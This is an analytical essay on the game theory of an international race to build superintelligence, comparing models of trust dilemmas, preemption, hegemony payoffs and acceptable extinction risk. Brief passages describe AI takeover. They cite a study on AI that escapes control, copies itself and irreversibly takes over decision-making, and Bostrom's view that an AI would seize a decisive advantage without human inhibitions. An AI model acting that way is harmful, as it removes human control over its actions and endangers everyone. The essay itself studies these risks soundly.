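Katzke and Futerman call the game a trust dilemma, also known as a Stag Hunt. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 to each side if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. On these payoffs, a state should hold back unless it thinks the rival is at least 89% likely to race, which fits their claim that verification could be "far from perfect" and still support an agreement. The threshold is this high mostly because they set the payoff for joint restraint at 10, five times what a lone racer gets. In the essay's game at a 12% risk, a state should hold back only if it thinks the rival is much less likely to race than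 that. Neither set of payoffs is based on measurement.

Katzke and Futerman's discussion of verification is more convincing than their payoffs. They draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to endanger the inspected state. This trade-off is severe for AI in general, because military and civilian systems look alike and both sides use them everywhere. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easier to single out, since it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see and that need not share a site with military systems. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to train with much less computing power. An agreement that depends on counting large data centres would then not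 lower a.

They also show how a state that fears only for its survival could still race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States refrains. Suppose it also considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. Building then carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome and refraining a 20% chance, so it builds. Refraining is worth 0.8 and building is worth 0.9h, so the United States would build if h is above 0.89, even if it places no extra value on hegemony. The result depends on equating defeat with extinction. If life under China were three-quarters of the way up from extinction to ordinary survival, and China's project also carried a 10% risk, refraining would be worth 0.935 and h would have to exceed 1.04 to justify building.

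The trust dilemma assumes a defensive state. Katzke and Futerman say they are modelling governments that want to prevent an adversary's dominance and do not want to expand, because advocates usually justify racing that way. This assumption is fair in a reply to Aschenbrenner, but the argument does not apply to a leader who values H so highly that he would break a joint pause even if the rival were certain to keep it. For him h exceeds 1/(1 − p), no verification system could make the pause attractive, and a well-informed rival would know it. The essay's model also includes a case, Deadlock, in which the risk is low, the gain from winning exceeds the loss from losing, and both sides prefer a joint race to a joint pause.

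Besides racing or holding back, a state may be able to sabotage its rival. Root (2026) models the United States and China in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* and finds that joint cooperation would produce the most economic growth, though the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. If states can sabotage each other, a state that declines to race need not wait to learn what its rival has built, but it also faces some of the danger of war that Katzke and Futerman attribute to the race.

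### Models in which somebody always builds

Formal work on AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, teams of differing ability each choose how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's choice determines the chance of disaster. Greater enmity between teams, meaning how much each would hate to see another succeed, leads them to give up more safety. So does having more competitors and, more surprisingly, knowing how far the others have got. Some team always finishes, so the model can show how dangerous a race becomes but not whether a state should enter one.

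Later models let players choose whether to race, but in several of them somebody is still certain to build the technology. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), two countries each develop AGI at a baseline or accelerated pace, and exactly one finishes first. The first to finish receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, they have equal chances of finishing first. If only one accelerates, the other finishes first with a probability x below one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents the harm from misuse, war or loss of control.

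Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3. Two cautious countries expect 6 each. A country that accelerates alone expects 7.6 − c, and its cautious rival expects 4.4 − c. If c is 1, accelerating against a cautious rival pays 6.6 instead of 6, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If c is 3, it pays 4.6, and mutual caution becomes an equilibrium. The general dividing line is

(0.5 − x)(A − B) = c

which in this example puts the switch at c = 1.6. Against a rival that has already accelerated, though, the choice is between 6 − c and 4.4 − c. The cost cancels, and the country should accelerate however large c is. The reason is that the model charges both countries the full cost as soon as either one speeds up. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might be more dangerous than one, and in that case caution would buy something even when the rival shows none.

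They also model a race that lasts many rounds, with some chance in each round that AGI arrives and ends the game. Suppose both countries keep to the baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. A cheat's head start then matters only if AGI arrives before the other side reacts. With c at 1 and a 10% chance of AGI per round, the cheat gains 0.16 from the head start but loses 1 from the permanent race that follows. If both paces bring the same returns before AGI arrives, cooperation holds, even though the one-round game with these numbers is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain early on, when AGI seems distant, than later. If AGI were 70% likely to arrive in the coming round, the head start would be worth 1.12, enough to make cheating worthwhile. The threat of retaliation also works only if each side notices when the other accelerates.

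The game in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* is closer to the question of a moratorium. Two states each choose to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, catastrophe is worth −C, and a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. A state that races has an 85% chance of keeping its system safe, and a state that pauses has a 100% chance but gives up speed. The value of speed depends on σ, the uncertainty about what building superintelligence will take. When σ is 0.2, racing against an equally capable rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 68%.

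Between equal rivals, a joint pause is worth 0.5 to each side. Breaking it is worth 0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which falls below 0.5 once C reaches about 0.76, so a joint pause is stable above that value. If the rival is already racing, pausing is worth 0.32 − 0.68 × 0.15C, because the racer will probably win and may then kill everyone. Joining the race is worth 0.425 − 0.15C, so pausing alone is the better choice only when C is at least about 2.2.

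These thresholds separate what the paper calls strategic worlds. *Preemption*, in which both sides race, lies below 0.76. *Trust*, a Stag Hunt, lies between 0.76 and 2.2. *Safe Harmony*, in which each side pauses whatever the other does, lies above 2.2. The fourth world, *Subversion*, arises only when the rivals are unequal. Suppose C is 1 and one side is far enough ahead to have a 73% chance of winning if both behave alike. The leader then prefers to pause even if the laggard races, and the laggard prefers to race even if the leader pauses, because its best chance of winning is to cut corners while the leader is careful. Aschenbrenner wants the leader to have a comfortable margin so that it has room to slow down, but in this case a leader that used its margin that way would give its rival an opening.

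In this report's notation C equals r/(h − r), the distance from extinction up to defeat divided by the distance from defeat up to victory. If r is 0.5 and hegemony is twice as good as survival, C is only 0.33 and both sides race. If hegemony is worth no more than survival, C is 1, and a joint pause can hold. The thresholds also depend heavily on the other assumptions. Halving σ to 0.1, so that speed leads to victory more reliably, raises them from 0.76 and 2.2 to about 1.6 and 8.9. Letting the loser keep 30% of the winner's payoff lowers them to about 0.23 and 1.2. The paper also argues that governments' perception of C is rising. Its evidence includes the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the network of safety institutes that followed. These show concern, but not that any government prefers a pause to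 a lead, which is the preference C measures.

When both states pause in the model, one of them still builds superintelligence, only safely, so each gets an even chance of H or R. The 2016 model and both RAND games all leave out S, survival without anyone's hegemony. An even chance of H or R is worth more than S only if h + r is greater than 2. With r at 0.5, these models therefore understate the value of a moratorium in which nobody builds for a state whose h is below 1.5, and overstate it for a state whose h is above 1.5. The essay and *The Manhattan Trap* do include the outcome in which nobody builds, which is the main reason they can treat an agreement as worth keeping for its own sake.

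### Tan's suicide region

The most pessimistic of the models belongs to Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. It gives a formal version of the "suicide region" that the Lowy Institute described. Two players are close to being able to deploy AGI. The first to deploy is the Leader and the other becomes the Follower. Let V be the value of the prize, D the cost of ruin, I the investment needed to deploy, and p the chance that the deployed system ruins everyone. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

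Leader: (1 − p)V − pD − I

Follower: −pD

The ruin term −pD appears in the payoffs for both leading and following, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better than following whenever V exceeds I/(1 − p). Tan calls this the preemption threshold, and it does not depend on D. Leading has a positive expected value only when V exceeds (I + pD)/(1 − p), the survival threshold. The suicide region lies between the two thresholds, where a player deploys at an expected loss because following would bring a larger loss.

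Take I = 1, D = 100 and p = 20%. The preemption threshold is 1.25 and the survival threshold is 26.25. With a prize of 10, the Leader expects 8 − 20 − 1 = −13 and the Follower expects −20, so each side hurries to deploy a system that it expects to harm it. If ruin were ten times as bad, the preemption threshold would still be 1.25 but the survival threshold would rise to 251.25, widening the range of prizes for which both sides race despite expecting a loss. Tan concludes that fear of a larger disaster does not slow the race, and predicts that even a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that people survive, would have little effect unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

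The algebra is sound, but it depends on having only two roles, leader and follower. The model assigns no payoff to the case in which both players wait. If that payoff is 0, the example becomes a Stag Hunt, with 0 for joint restraint, −13 for leading and −20 for following. The survival threshold is the break-even condition with an investment cost added, so the suicide region is the set of cases in which both sides would prefer that nobody deployed.

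Tan replies that the race is already under way, so a rival's acceleration is the default. He contrasts this with the RAND model, which he reads as describing countries that have yet to start. His assumption amounts to setting *a*, the probability that the rival deploys, at 1. At any lower value, deploying is still worth −13 while waiting is worth −20*a*, so waiting is better as long as the rival is less than 65% likely to deploy. If the loss from ruin is 1,000 instead of 100, waiting is better up to 96.5%. Once joint restraint is possible, then, a larger catastrophe makes it easier to sustain, which is the opposite of Tan's conclusion. A warning shot that raised both sides' estimates of *D* could therefore do some good. Tan expects a player to return to ordinary cost-benefit reasoning if monitoring shows that its rival cannot deploy for a long time. He adds that monitoring may trigger a sprint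 when it shows that a rival is about to finish, which is a serious objection to relying on verification alone.

The cancellation also requires the danger to be the same whoever deploys. If the Leader has a 20% risk because it rushed and the rival has a 10% risk because it did not have to rush, as in this section's first example, the risks differ. With a prize of 10, leading is still worth −13, but following is now worth −10, so the player should let the rival go first. Ruin no longer cancels, and a larger D counts against rushing.

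Tan's own account of safety further weakens this single-moment comparison. He assumes that the chance of a safe system rises with research time, as 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent and λ the rate of learning. If five years of research bring the risk down to 20%, ten years bring it down to 4%. Deploying after ten years would be worth 9.6 − 4 − 1 = 4.6 to the Leader, compared with −13 after five. The thresholds leave out this gain because they compare the two roles when the only alternative to deploying is watching the other side deploy. Tan leaves the value of waiting to future research, though that is mostly what a state needs to know when deciding whether to hold back.

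Tan's remedies change the payoffs. A treaty that guaranteed the loser a share of the prize would make losing the race less frightening. In his example, the share would have to be about 49% to delay deployment until it was worthwhile for both sides together. That is a lot to ask of a likely winner, though Aschenbrenner's offer of shared benefits to China has the same purpose. Tan also proposes a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to equal twice the cost of ruin, and he accepts that nobody could post it.

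A separate model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives some support to the idea that competitors may race towards an outcome they expect to be bad. In the model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts effort towards speed and makes the resulting AGI more dangerous. These results apply to governments only to the extent that governments also trade safety for speed under competition.

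### Believing one's own AI is safer

A state may think it would build superintelligence more carefully than its rival would. Tan calls the extra incentive this creates the "saviour premium". If D is the loss from ruin, and a player puts its own risk at 15% and its rival's at 25%, then leading instead of following lowers the expected loss by D × (25% − 15%). With D at 100, the premium is 10, equal to the whole prize in the example. The preemption threshold falls below zero, so the player would deploy even if winning brought it nothing. Because the premium grows with D, the people most afraid of extinction have the strongest incentive to go first. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, each of whom presents his own company as the safer developer.

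Unlike the other arguments for racing, this one is based on the survival of humanity, and it could be correct. If a rival is certain to deploy a system with a 25% chance of killing everyone, replacing it with one that has a 15% chance saves lives in expectation. But this assumes that the rival will deploy. Going first lowers the risk of extinction only if one's own risk is smaller than the rival's risk multiplied by the probability that the rival deploys. At 15% and 25%, the rival must be more than 60% likely to deploy. In Katzke and Futerman's example, China has a 20% chance of building. Even if a Chinese system carried a 25% risk of extinction, the total risk would be 5% if the United States refrained, against 10% if it built. In that example, the United States would be making extinction more likely in order to avoid defeat.

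The belief is also hard to check, and both sides can easily hold it at once. If each thinks its own system carries a 15% risk and the other's 25%, at least one of them must be wrong. The rival's risk can also change. In the first example of this section, it was 10% when the rival was left alone and 20% when it was under pressure. A state that expects its own system's risk to stay at 15% and has an even chance of winning would face an average risk of 17.5% if it entered the race, and at most 10% if it stayed out.

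## How much permanent hegemony could be worth

Permanence alone doesn't make h arbitrarily large, because h compares hegemony with survival, and humanity might survive without a hegemon for just as long. A leader may value a million years of dominance more than a thousand, but the alternative could also be a million years of survival.

### Why duration cancels

Suppose a leader values a year of ordinary survival at 1, a year of hegemony at 1.2 and a year after extinction at 0. Over a century, survival is worth 100 and hegemony 120, so h is 1.2 and the break-even risk is 17%. Over a billion years, survival is worth a billion and hegemony 1.2 billion, and h is still 1.2. If both outcomes last T years, then

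h = (value of a year of hegemony × T)/(value of a year of survival × T)

and T cancels. A longer future makes winning worth more, but it makes extinction worse by the same factor. A leader who dwells on the million years of rule he might win has to count the million years of human life he might end.

Duration affects the break-even risk if hegemony would help humanity last longer. Suppose war and engineered plagues have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year while states compete, and a hegemon could cut this to 0.01%. Humanity would then last 1,000 years on average without a hegemon and 10,000 years with one. Even if each year were no better under the hegemon, h would be 10 and the break-even risk would be 90%.

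This is probably the most defensible argument for a large h, but it assumes that the state would never get another chance at the same protection. If safe superintelligence arrived in 20 years, a state that waited would face a total risk of about 2% (0.1% a year) and could then have that protection. Racing would be the better choice only if p were below 2%. A treaty that made the world equally safe would also raise S as much as hegemony raises H.

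### More resources, or better values

If permanence does not make hegemony vastly more valuable than survival, then hegemony can be that valuable only if each year of it is much better than a year of survival or the state controls much more. For a state that controls a quarter of the world's resources, would control all of them as hegemon, and cares only about what it controls, h is 4 and the break-even risk is 75%.

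Other countries' resources also feed and house people, though, and most leaders would put some value on that. Let v be the value a leader places on resources others control, relative to the same resources under his own control. If hegemony is worth 1, survival without hegemony is worth 0.25 + 0.75v, and the break-even risk is 0.75 × (1 − v).

| Value of resources in other hands (v) | h | Break-even risk |
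|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 37.5% |
| 0 | 4 | 75% |

The prize is therefore large only for a leader who places very little value on how everyone else lives. Aschenbrenner, who claims not to know the right values, could hardly set v close to zero. In S, the "other hands" belong not only to the rival but also to allies and neutral countries whose way of life the leader may admire.

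The prospect of settling space doesn't necessarily raise h. The LessWrong commenter who thought the gain from victory could exceed the loss from doom had the resources of the whole reachable universe in mind. If humanity would settle space without a hegemon too, and the state would get a quarter of it, those resources multiply H and S equally and h stays at 4. A state that expected only a thousandth of the galaxies without hegemony would have an h of 1,000 and a break-even risk of 99.9%, but only if its leader considered every other human society no better than empty space.

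The other possibility is that without hegemony nobody would settle space at all. Delay alone cannot cause this, since waiting some decades for a safe superintelligence takes up only a tiny fraction of a future of billions of years. The advocate would have to argue that rival states could never settle space, or would wreck what they settled.

### Who receives the payoff

The calculation so far treats the state as a single person who bears the extinction risk and receives the gains from hegemony. But the risk falls on all eight billion people, while the gains may go to few of them. Suppose dominance would make life twice as good for the state's 300 million citizens and change nothing for anyone else. A leader who counts only his citizens has an h of 2 and would accept a risk of up to 50%. One who counts everybody equally has an h of 1.04 and would accept a risk of up to 3.6%.

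The group that benefits could be even smaller. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that an individual or small group could take control of AGI that works exactly as intended and use it to dominate the world. If 100,000 insiders had lives 100 times as good as before, they would gain in expectation from racing at any risk below 99%. Averaged over humanity, h would be 1.0012, which justifies a risk of at most about one in 800, and less if the insiders' rule made everyone else worse off.

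Citizens might not be able to correct this afterwards, because the obedient robotic soldiers that Aschenbrenner expects to protect a dictator from revolt would protect him from his own people as well as from conquered ones. A citizen deciding whether to support a race should therefore consider how much of H she would receive. Under some regimes, her own h could be below 1.

### Whether dominance would last

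Permanence cannot make h vast, but h can be small if dominance does not last. If dominance has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it lasts 1/0.01, or 100, years on average. Suppose that a year of dominance is worth twice a year of ordinary survival, that the world returns to ordinary survival after a collapse, and that humanity lasts 10,000 years either way.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Expected years of dominance | h | Break-even risk |
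|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1.01 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 6,300 | 1.63 | 39% |
| 0% | 10,000 | 2 | 50% |

A leader who expects his dominance to last a century risks 10,000 years of human life to gain 100 better ones. In this case, a longer human future does count against racing, because it increases the loss from extinction without increasing the gain from dominance.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the case for something close to the bottom row. Regimes have usually decayed because rulers die, successors reinterpret the founders' aims, and officials pursue their own. AI systems need not age, and many exact copies could store a regime's aims and check one another for errors, much as computers already protect data from corruption. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that institutions run by such systems could pursue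 almost any fixed set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, provided nobody outside was strong enough to overthrow them. This is a claim about what would be technically possible. A government would still have to build the institution and get its aims right the first time, because any mistake in them would last as long as the institution did.

The same properties would also entrench an AI that had escaped control. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that digital code can be copied perfectly and at no cost and run on all available hardware, while human minds cannot. They expect AI systems to take over decision-making irreversibly, and one system eventually to dominate the others. In their baseline, the permanent ruler is this AI, and people do well only if its goals match theirs. So an advocate who cites lock-in as a reason to expect H to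 last has also given a reason to expect loss of control to last.

A state would also need to stay ahead of everyone else. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued in 2025 that one country might outgrow the rest of the world without conquering anybody. Countries that grow at the same rate keep the same shares of the world economy. But if AI does the work and the research, a larger economy can run more AI, so growth may speed up as the economy expands.

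Suppose a country's growth rate is proportional to its size. One country starts at size 2, growing 2% a year, and another starts at size 1, growing 1%. After 40 years the first has reached 10 and the second 1.7. After 49 years the first has reached 100 and the second has not quite doubled. No economy could grow this way for long, because land and energy would run out, but the leader might by then be too far ahead to catch. The example also assumes that the smaller country learns nothing from the larger one. Sceptics of a decisive advantage mainly doubt this assumption.

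### Whether a lead would be decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the gap between rivals' AI capabilities may matter more than the level either reaches, whereas advocates of racing often write as if some level of capability would give its owner power over everyone at a lower level. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example, a state whose AI has reached level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. They cite Ding and Dafoe's work on the history of general-purpose technologies, which suggests that AI gains are unlikely to turn quickly into military dominance. Armies still need large numbers of weapons, and slow progress in robotics could limit how fast even a very clever AI could manufacture them.

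A wide lead may be hard to gain. If each advance takes more computing power and data than the last, pushing the frontier takes more resources than catching up. A follower can also train its own system on the leader's outputs (distillation) or steal the leader's model. People generally rate AI companies at two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means withstanding the best-resourced state attackers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any quick fix could get them to four or five. A rival that saw itself falling hopelessly behind might also resort to the sabotage and strikes that Katzke and Futerman describe.

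They accept that none of this is conclusive, since AI might improve defences against theft, and an intelligence explosion might give one state a lead before others could react. Like Katzke and Futerman, they respond to the second possibility by arguing that such fast progress makes loss of control more likely, and that a state that has lost control of its AI has no strategic advantage.

These doubts reduce h in a simple way. Let d be the probability that a state which races and survives actually gains hegemony, and suppose it otherwise ends up with ordinary survival. The effective payoff ratio is then

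1 + d(h − 1)

If hegemony is worth twice as much as survival and d is 50%, the effective ratio is 1.5 and the break-even risk falls from 50% to 33%. If d is 10%, the break-even risk is 9%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same adjustment in a game between two states, cutting the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, equal to the payoff for joint restraint. A state then gains nothing by racing if the other holds back, so racing is no longer always the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to rely only on the order of the payoffs, and the tie is a matter of judgement.

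These doubts apply equally to a rival's hegemony. If model theft and sabotage would keep the United States from dominating China, they would also keep China from dominating the United States, which gives either state less reason to race out of fear.

A state with a decisive advantage would also have to choose to use it. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who popularised the term, considered in the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) why a project run by people might not. Most people want only a limited amount of resources, so they would rather keep what they have than gamble it to get everything. Many settle for a good enough outcome instead of seeking the best one. They may be unsure whether their advantage really is decisive, or fear what their own colleagues would do with unchecked power. Bostrom thought an AI with the same advantage would probably lack these inhibitions.

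His first reason matters most for the expected-utility argument. A leader who would not gamble a secure position for world domination has a low h, no matter how much there is to win.

### A ceiling on utility

Bounded utility is utility that can never exceed some ceiling, however large the prize. It puts a limit on the risk a leader can rationally accept. Let B be the highest value h could ever take. Racing is better only if h exceeds 1/(1 − p), and h is never more than B, so racing can be better only if

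1/(1 − p) < B

which means that p must be below 1 − 1/B. With a B of 2, no prize justifies a risk above 50%, even if it includes every galaxy. With a B of 1.25, the limit is 20%.

The limit is also the share of the distance from extinction to the best possible outcome that lies beyond ordinary survival. A leader who places ordinary survival 80% of the way up can gain at most the remaining 20%, and should accept at most a 20% risk of extinction to get it. A ceiling on utility therefore restrains leaders who are fairly content with the world. But a leader who placed ordinary survival only 1% of the way up would have a B of 100 and could accept a 99% risk, even with bounded utility.

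The limit also rises if holding back is worse than ordinary survival. In the earlier example of a rival certain to race, holding back was worth only 0.45. With B at 1.25, a state sure of winning could then accept a risk of up to 64%.

Bounding utility has its own philosophical problems, since a person whose utility is near the bound would give up enormous further gains to avoid slight risks. But utility can be unbounded and still rise so slowly that very large gains add little. How much risk is acceptable then depends on how slowly it rises.

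### Jones's trade of growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, applies standard economic measures of welfare to this question. He supposes that society can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes, and that each year of use raises consumption by 10% and brings a 1% chance of human extinction. He deliberately chose a growth rate favorable to AI. He calls the risk figure "completely made up" and uses it to show how the trade-off works.

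In Jones's model, society should stop running the AI when another year's growth no longer makes up for another year's risk. This happens when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, ten being the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. In the United States, a year of life is now worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, a ratio of roughly six, so running the AI is worthwhile at first. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the ratio rises towards ten.

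How fast utility rises with consumption depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and total utility approaches a ceiling.

With logarithmic utility, the ratio reaches ten only after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is one in three. With γ at 2, it reaches ten after 4.5 years, when consumption is up 57% and the total risk is 4%. With γ at 3, society accepts a total risk of 2%. If the AI were twice as dangerous, with a 2% yearly risk, society should never run it, whichever γ is right, because the ratio would have to be below five for society to start and it is already six.

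Even with logarithmic utility, a 55-fold rise in consumption gives an h of only 1.67, because utility rises from 6 to 10 on Jones's scale, where death is 0.

In his second model, the extinction risk comes all at once, when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With it, consumption either grows 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately (an extreme case of what economists call a singularity), and the death rate either stays the same or halves. The table gives the highest extinction risk at which adopting the AI is still worthwhile.

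| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the γ = 2 row, utility has a ceiling. On a scale where death is 0, average American utility today is 6, and no amount of consumption could raise it above 7. Infinite consumption would therefore add at most 1, a seventh of the maximum, and the risk limit would be 14% if people otherwise stayed as rich as they are now. In Jones's calculation, ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, which lowers the limit to 7.1%. If γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and society should accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption. Jones finds this result unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer a higher γ.

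Longer life makes a much larger difference because, as Jones puts it, reductions in mortality are "in the same units" as extinction risk. Extra consumption adds less and less to a person's well-being, but in his model an extra year of life is as good as any other. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and raises the limit on acceptable extinction risk from about 5% to 29% when γ is 2. Duration matters here because the AI adds years that people would not otherwise live. When Jones discounts the future less, the limit for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls to 3.1% if death rates stay the same but rises to 91% if they halve.

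Growiec and Prettner also compare AI-driven abundance with extinction. They find that if the risk of extinction cannot be cut to zero, a planner acting for humanity would often prefer not to develop AI that can do all human work. As in Jones's model, this result no longer holds if utility is unbounded.

This weakens the case for seeking hegemony for its wealth, especially for the leader of a country that is already rich. Jones notes that poor people should be more willing than rich ones to gamble for higher living standards. At a γ of 2 or more, the leader of a country with average American consumption could justify a risk of a few per cent, but not 20% or 50%.

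Even that overstates the value of hegemony, because Jones compares adopting AI with never having it. A state that holds back until superintelligence is safe would get the growth later, and other countries would get it too. Only the benefits that dominance adds or brings sooner count towards H.

Jones's model leaves out much of what many leaders seek from hegemony, such as security, prestige and power over others. Economists chose these values of γ to describe consumption, and nobody knows whether the desire for power fades as quickly as the desire for consumption. An advocate could say that it fades more slowly, but would then be defending the race by appeal to an insatiable desire for power. The model also leaves out making AI safer through delay or spending. Jones later studied spending in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), which finds that at least 1%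 of GDP a year would be justified in most of his scenarios.

### Bostrom's calculation for longer lives

The largest risk limits come from assuming greater life extension than Jones did. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette, because everyone now alive will die without some medical breakthrough.

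He assumes that people now have 40 years left to live on average. Superintelligence might hold everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

or whenever p is below 97.1%. This is the break-even formula with an h of 35. If each year after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 98.6%, and if ten times as good, 99.7%. With a much smaller medical gain, from 40 remaining years to 60, the limits are 33.3%, 66.7% and 93.3%.

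Diminishing returns on years of life lower the acceptable risk only slightly. Bostrom uses a γ of 0.26, a typical value in health economics. A life 35 times as long is then worth about 14 times as much, and the limit falls from 97% to 93%. The same γ is enough to explain why, as Bostrom observes, few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once.

The result depends far more on the assumption that the alternative to launching now is never launching. Bostrom drops it in his later models, where safety research lowers the risk over time and the question is how long to wait. If the risk starts at 50% and research reduces it by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years, according to a table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay is eight months, and at 5% there should be no delay. Bostrom sums up his advice as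 "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he adds a later stage in which researchers can study a finished system before releasing it, he often finds a short pause at that stage worthwhile.

These delays are short partly because Bostrom assumes a death rate that is too high for the near future. To give people 40 more years on average, he has 2.5% of them die every year from the start. He also reports that 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.8% of humanity a year. That rate would rise as today's population aged, but it is more accurate for a delay of a few years. Using 0.8% in Bostrom's formula lengthens the best delay for a starting risk of 20% from eight months to roughly a decade.

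The same correction applies to the risk worth taking to avoid a delay. If waiting ten years would make superintelligence completely safe, launching now is better for people alive today only when p is below about 21% at Bostrom's death rate, or about 7% at the current death rate. Those limits are still substantial, and a leader who cares about the people who would die during the wait has a real reason to hurry.

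But this is a reason to want superintelligence soon, and it gives little support to seeking hegemony. If a joint project or a cautious rival discovered a cure for ageing and shared it, people would live longer in S as well, and the benefit would cancel out of h. Longer lives favour dominance only if a state would withhold the cure from others or expects others to withhold it. Bostrom sets aside whether the leading country's citizens, or the people who launch the system, would gain more than everyone else, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He also counts only people now alive, so his figures leave out the loss of future generations.

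Bostrom points out that the old and the sick should prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy, because they have less time to wait for a safer one. An elderly leader with perhaps ten years to live therefore has a personal reason to hurry that most of the people he would put at risk do not share, though Bostrom adds that this doesn't apply if he is thinking of his grandchildren.

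## How bad extinction is compared with defeat

The break-even risk of extinction is W/(W + D), where W is the gain from hegemony and D the loss from extinction, both measured from ordinary survival. D depends heavily on whom the leader counts. A leader who thinks of his grandchildren has reason to accept less risk than one who thinks only of himself, and much less if he also counts other countries and people not yet born.

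### Whose losses count

Suppose a leader expects dominance to make his own remaining years 50% better and the lives of his 300 million citizens 10% better. Other countries would catch up eventually, so only people now alive would benefit. Nobody outside the country would be better or worse off. He takes the number of future people from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who calculated that 500 trillion are still to come if humanity lasts another ten million years.

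| Whose losses count | Gain, in lives | Loss, in lives | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader alone | 0.5 | 1 | 33% |
| The nation | 30 million | 300 million | 9% |
| Everyone alive | 30 million | 8 billion | 0.4% |
| Everyone alive and all future generations | 30 million | 500 trillion | 1 in 17 million |

If the extinction risk is 20%, racing is a good bet for a leader who counts only himself but a very bad one for a leader who counts future generations, even with the same technology, rival and prize. The second leader would be giving up 100 trillion lives in expectation for a benefit equivalent to 24 million lives.

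The limit in the last row holds only if the benefit ends. If every later generation of citizens also gained 10%, the gain would grow in proportion to the loss and the limit would go back up to 0.4%. A leader may also care less about future people than about present ones, but even if he gave each future life a thousandth of the weight of a present one, he should accept a risk of only about 1 in 17,000.

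Philosophers disagree about whether the last row should count. Some hold that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves, since people who never exist miss nothing. Others follow Derek Parfit, who thought the difference between a war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. The first view does little to help the case for racing, because counting only people now alive still limits the acceptable risk of extinction to 0.4%.

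### The price governments already put on death

A government can put a very high cost on extinction even if it doesn't care about future generations. US agencies estimate how much people will pay to avoid small risks of death, mostly from the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay, and convert this into the value of a statistical life. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, which means people would pay about $1,180 each to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying.

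Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, apply this method to disasters that would kill at least five billion people. Lowering the risk of such a disaster over a decade by a tenth of a percentage point would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value this at $646 billion, using the department's lowest figure for a life ($7 million) and discounting the benefit by 7% a year. Americans alive today would receive about $517 billion of it. The programme they propose, covering pandemics, nuclear war and AI, would cost less than $400 billion. With assumptions they consider more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. The programme's effect on the risk is their judgement, but the value of a tenth-of-a-point reduction does not depend on it.

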